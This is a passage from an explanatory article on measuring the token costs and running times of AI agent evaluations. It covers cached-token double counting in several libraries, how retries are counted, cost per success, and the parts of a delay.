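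The third mistake occurred in a module for the website software Drupal that measures what sites spend on AI. The module charged for cached tokens twice with OpenAI and Gemini but not with Anthropic. Drupal's *Stop double-charging cached tokens on OpenAI and Gemini* corrects this by subtracting cached tokens from the input count for the first two providers, and it recalculates the cost of past calls. The developers could repair old records because the module had stored the raw counts as well as the calculated cost. Oleksiy Syvokon fixed a similar mistake in the code editor Zed, which had added cached tokens to a Google total that already contained them.

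### Discrepancies in published software

Masters and colleagues catalogue 37 discrepancies, including nine in tokens and cost and six in timing. The largest token counts come from a single request to Claude, for which two counting methods gave 260,421 and 130,213 tokens. Masters and colleagues describe this as a conflict between OpenTelemetry's convention, which includes cached tokens, and Anthropic's, which excludes them.

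The numbers fit a plain double count better. The difference between them is 130,208, so nearly the whole request was probably cached input that one tool added twice. Under Anthropic's convention, the main input count would have been about five tokens, not 130,213. The Langfuse bug report that Masters and colleagues cite also describes double counting. Langfuse sets a separate price for each type of token, which works only if each token belongs to just one type.

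In another case, LiteLLM, which lets programs use many providers through one interface, estimated the cost of Claude calls at $0.091 when Anthropic's billing page showed $0.054, an overestimate of 68%. Masters and colleagues cite bug reports for both cases but don't say whether the developers have fixed the bugs. LiteLLM's developers did merge a fix for a separate double count in streamed calls to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to CodSpeed's *fix(bedrock): avoid double-counting cache tokens in Anthropic Messages streaming usage*.

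Streaming causes several of these errors because the token counts arrive in pieces, as the reply does. The JavaScript version of LangChain, a library for building agents, counted cache reads twice in streamed calls. Another LangChain bug caused the library to report 0 input tokens instead of 472 when a streamed call used tools. The developers have fixed the second bug, according to SemanticDiff's *fix(anthropic): streaming token counting to defer input tokens until completion*.

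Providers also make accounting mistakes. In *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing*, a developer posted the counts for a call with 4,583 input tokens. OpenAI's API had reported 3,945 of them as cache reads and 4,580 as cache writes, a total of 8,525. If OpenAI had billed both counts in full, the input would have cost about five times as much as it should. A later reply, apparently from OpenAI, called this a bug and said the company had fixed it and would calculate refunds.

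Evaluators can catch such errors with simple checks. With OpenAI, cache reads and writes together can't exceed total input. With Anthropic, a count of zero output tokens is suspicious because even an empty reply has some, according to Glitch9's description of its usage fields. LiteLLM recommends first comparing its logged token counts with the provider's raw counts. If the counts match but the costs don't, it recommends calculating the cost by hand from the published prices.

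Only four of the 15 token, cost and timing entries in the catalogue compare two figures for the same call or output. Some of the others aren't accounting errors. The coding assistant aider lists costs of $0, $8.46 and $14.41 for one model on three leaderboards, but the leaderboards use different tasks, and a cost of $0 for a paid model probably means that nobody recorded it. One training program took 5,189 seconds for work that another did in 1,657 seconds on identical hardware, which is most likely a real difference in speed. The catalogue is good evidence that software miscounts cached tokens, but weaker evidence of how often timing rules mislead readers.

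### Retries and lost runs

When SWE-agent retries a call, it counts the tokens from every attempt, while mini-swe-agent counts only those from the last attempt. Masters and colleagues say that SWE-agent's method overstates the cost of a task with retries by 30% to 100%, but it overstates the cost only if the earlier attempts were free.

Whether a failed attempt uses tokens depends on when it fails. A provider that rejects a request because of a rate limit normally hasn't processed it, so the attempt adds no tokens under either method. But if the connection breaks halfway through a reply, the model has already generated tokens. LiteLLM's *v1.85.7* recovers the output tokens of interrupted Claude replies and records partial spending on failed calls. When a reply is interrupted, SWE-agent's total is closer to the bill, and mini-swe-agent's is too low.

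The reason for a retry matters when evaluators compare agents. If an agent writes a program, sees it fail a test and tries again, the extra tokens are part of how it works and belong in its cost. If the harness repeats a call after a network fault, or the evaluator reruns a whole task after an outage, the agent didn't cause the extra spending, but the evaluator still paid for it. A report can give the two amounts separately and include both in the total, so that readers can use the figure that suits their question. A company estimating what a particular provider would cost should include the cost of the faults it can expect from that provider.

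When the number of tokens a lost call used is unknown, the evaluator can use the cap on output tokens to calculate an upper limit on the reply's cost. If the harness allowed 12,000 output tokens at $15 per million, the lost reply cost at most $0.18.

#### Costs that depend on other runs

Caching makes the cost of a single run harder to determine, because a run costs less when it can reuse tokens that another run stored. Suppose ten runs begin with the same 9,000 tokens of instructions, at the prices from the worked call and with five-minute storage. If they start one after another within the cache's lifetime, the first writes the instructions to the cache and the other nine read them, for a total of about $0.06. Anthropic makes a cache entry available only once the first response has begun, so if all ten start at the same moment, each may write its own copy. The total would then be about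 $0.34 for the same work.

Delays can raise the cost too. Anthropic counts a cache entry's five-minute lifetime from the start of the last request that used it. If the agent waits six minutes for a test suite or a rate limit, the entry may have expired, and the next call would have to write it again. For the 9,000 tokens, this raises the cost from $0.0027 to about $0.034, or 12.5 times as much. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, rewriting the entry would cost fifty times as much as reading it.

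OpenAI's users can also miss the cache by sending many requests at once. OpenAI stores cached results on individual machines, and traffic above 15 requests per minute can overflow to machines that don't have them. Evaluators who want comparable costs can therefore calculate each run's cost as if it had started with an empty cache, and report the actual bill beside it.

### Cost per success

Many runs that produce nothing useful still use tokens, so the average cost of successful runs understates what a success costs. A better measure divides all spending by the number of successes:

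- cost per success = total spending / successes

This equals the average cost of a successful run, plus the average cost of an unsuccessful run multiplied by the number of unsuccessful runs per success. Agents A and B from the earlier example, with invented costs, show how much this can matter:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 54 at $1.00 | 57 at $1.20 |
| Scored runs without success | 36 at $2.00 | 41 at $0.90 |
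| Runs without a score | 10 at $0.50 | 2 at $0.50 |
| Total spending | $131.00 | $106.30 |
| Cost per success, scored runs only | $2.33 | $1.85 |
| Cost per success, all runs | $2.43 | $1.86 |

A's successful runs are cheaper than B's, but A costs more per success once failed runs are included, because its wrong answers cost twice as much as its right ones. Leaving out the runs without a score changes A's cost per success by only ten cents. Outages add little to the cost here because the lost runs ended early. If those runs had crashed after several hours of work, they could have cost more than the others.

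The MAESTRO records suggest that expensive failures are common. If their medians of 78,523 tokens for failed runs and 11,586 for successful ones were the average amounts, the number of tokens per success would depend on the success rate as follows:

| Success rate | Tokens per success | Compared with a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 31,200 | 2.7 times |
| 50% | about 90,100 | 7.8 times |
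| 20% | about 325,700 | 28 times |

Even if four in every five runs succeeded, failed runs would use almost two thirds of all tokens. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of MAESTRO's token use, because totals depend on averages and Masters and colleagues give medians. A few very long runs could make the averages much higher than the medians. The difference in dollars may also be smaller than the difference in tokens, since a larger share of the input in long runs usually comes from the cache.

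Cost per success is the price of a finished task only if the user can recognize a failure at no cost and another attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The second condition doesn't hold for some tasks. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the agent DeepSWE-preview five times on every task, it never solved almost half of them, so further attempts on those tasks would mostly waste money. Cost per success is also undefined for an agent with no successes, and it ignores damage from a wrong answer, such as a refund to the wrong customer.

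Kapoor and colleagues recommend dollar costs to companies choosing an agent, but point out that prices change over time and depend on the provider, which makes dollar costs a poor basis for comparing models scientifically. If evaluators publish the number of tokens of each kind, anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change. A single total isn't enough, because 10,000 input tokens can cost $0.0057 or $0.0300, depending on how many are of each kind.

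The cost of developing an agent is harder to assign to individual runs. Kapoor and colleagues automatically searched for shorter prompts for agents that look up documents to answer questions. With GPT-3.5, the shorter prompts reduced the cost of each use by 53% compared with the standard prompts, at similar accuracy. The search cost money, so the new agents became cheaper overall only after 1,350 tasks. Evaluators can report development spending, including the cost of failed experiments, as a one-time cost. Adding it to the cost of the runs would make the cost per success depend on how many tasks the benchmark has.

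### The parts of a delay

Running times are harder to check than costs because no provider sends a bill for them. The time between the start and end of a run combines delays with very different causes. In this invented run they add up to ten minutes:

| Part | Time | Mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Container start-up | 30 s | The evaluator's computers |
| Model time | 240 s | The model, the provider's load and the cache |
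| Tool time | 150 s | The agent's choice of tools and the speed of the container |
| Rate-limit waiting | 180 s | The evaluator's quota and the number of simultaneous runs |

A company with a higher quota and a container that is already running would wait 390 seconds instead of the full ten minutes. Someone comparing the speed of two agents should probably use the shorter figure too. The full ten minutes are useful for planning the next evaluation. Cheaper tokens don't necessarily shorten the wait, because OpenAI bills cached tokens at a discount but still counts them toward its limit on tokens per minute.

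Benchmarks differ in when they start and stop timing a run, sometimes within the same project. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, contains two scripts that give different times for the same task. The difference is at least 30 seconds because of a fixed pause, plus 5 to 15 seconds for starting a virtual machine. This adds more than half to the time of a one-minute task, but only about 2% to that of a half-hour task. Masters and colleagues report that SWE-bench's times are also systematically longer when its containers run on the cloud service Modal than in Docker, the usual container software, but they don't say by how much.

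Inspect has separate timers for the time a run spends working and waiting, so readers who have both numbers can decide whether to count the waiting. This makes the timers closer to a solution than to an ambiguity, which is how Masters and colleagues classify them in their catalogue. The ambiguity arises only if a paper gives one of the numbers and calls it "running time".

When tool calls overlap, their durations add up to more than the elapsed time. If an agent starts three searches at once and each takes 20 seconds, the searches use 60 seconds of tool time, but the user waits only 20. Evaluators should therefore record when each call started and ended.

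Runs that time out can make average times misleading, much as missing runs can distort scores. Suppose an agent makes ten runs with a limit of 600 seconds. Seven finish after 100, 150, 200, 250, 300, 400 and 500 seconds, and three reach the limit. The average is 271 seconds for the finished runs alone, which leaves out the three slowest. Counting those three as 600 seconds each raises the average to 370, which is still too low if they needed longer. The median of all ten runs is 350 seconds however long the three would have taken, so the median is safer to report when fewer than half of the runs time out.

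How time is measured can also determine whether a run fails. With a limit of 500 seconds on total time, the ten-minute run in the table would time out and probably count against the agent, although the model and tools needed only 390 seconds. If the evaluator excluded container start-up and rate-limit waiting, the same run would finish with more than 100 seconds left.
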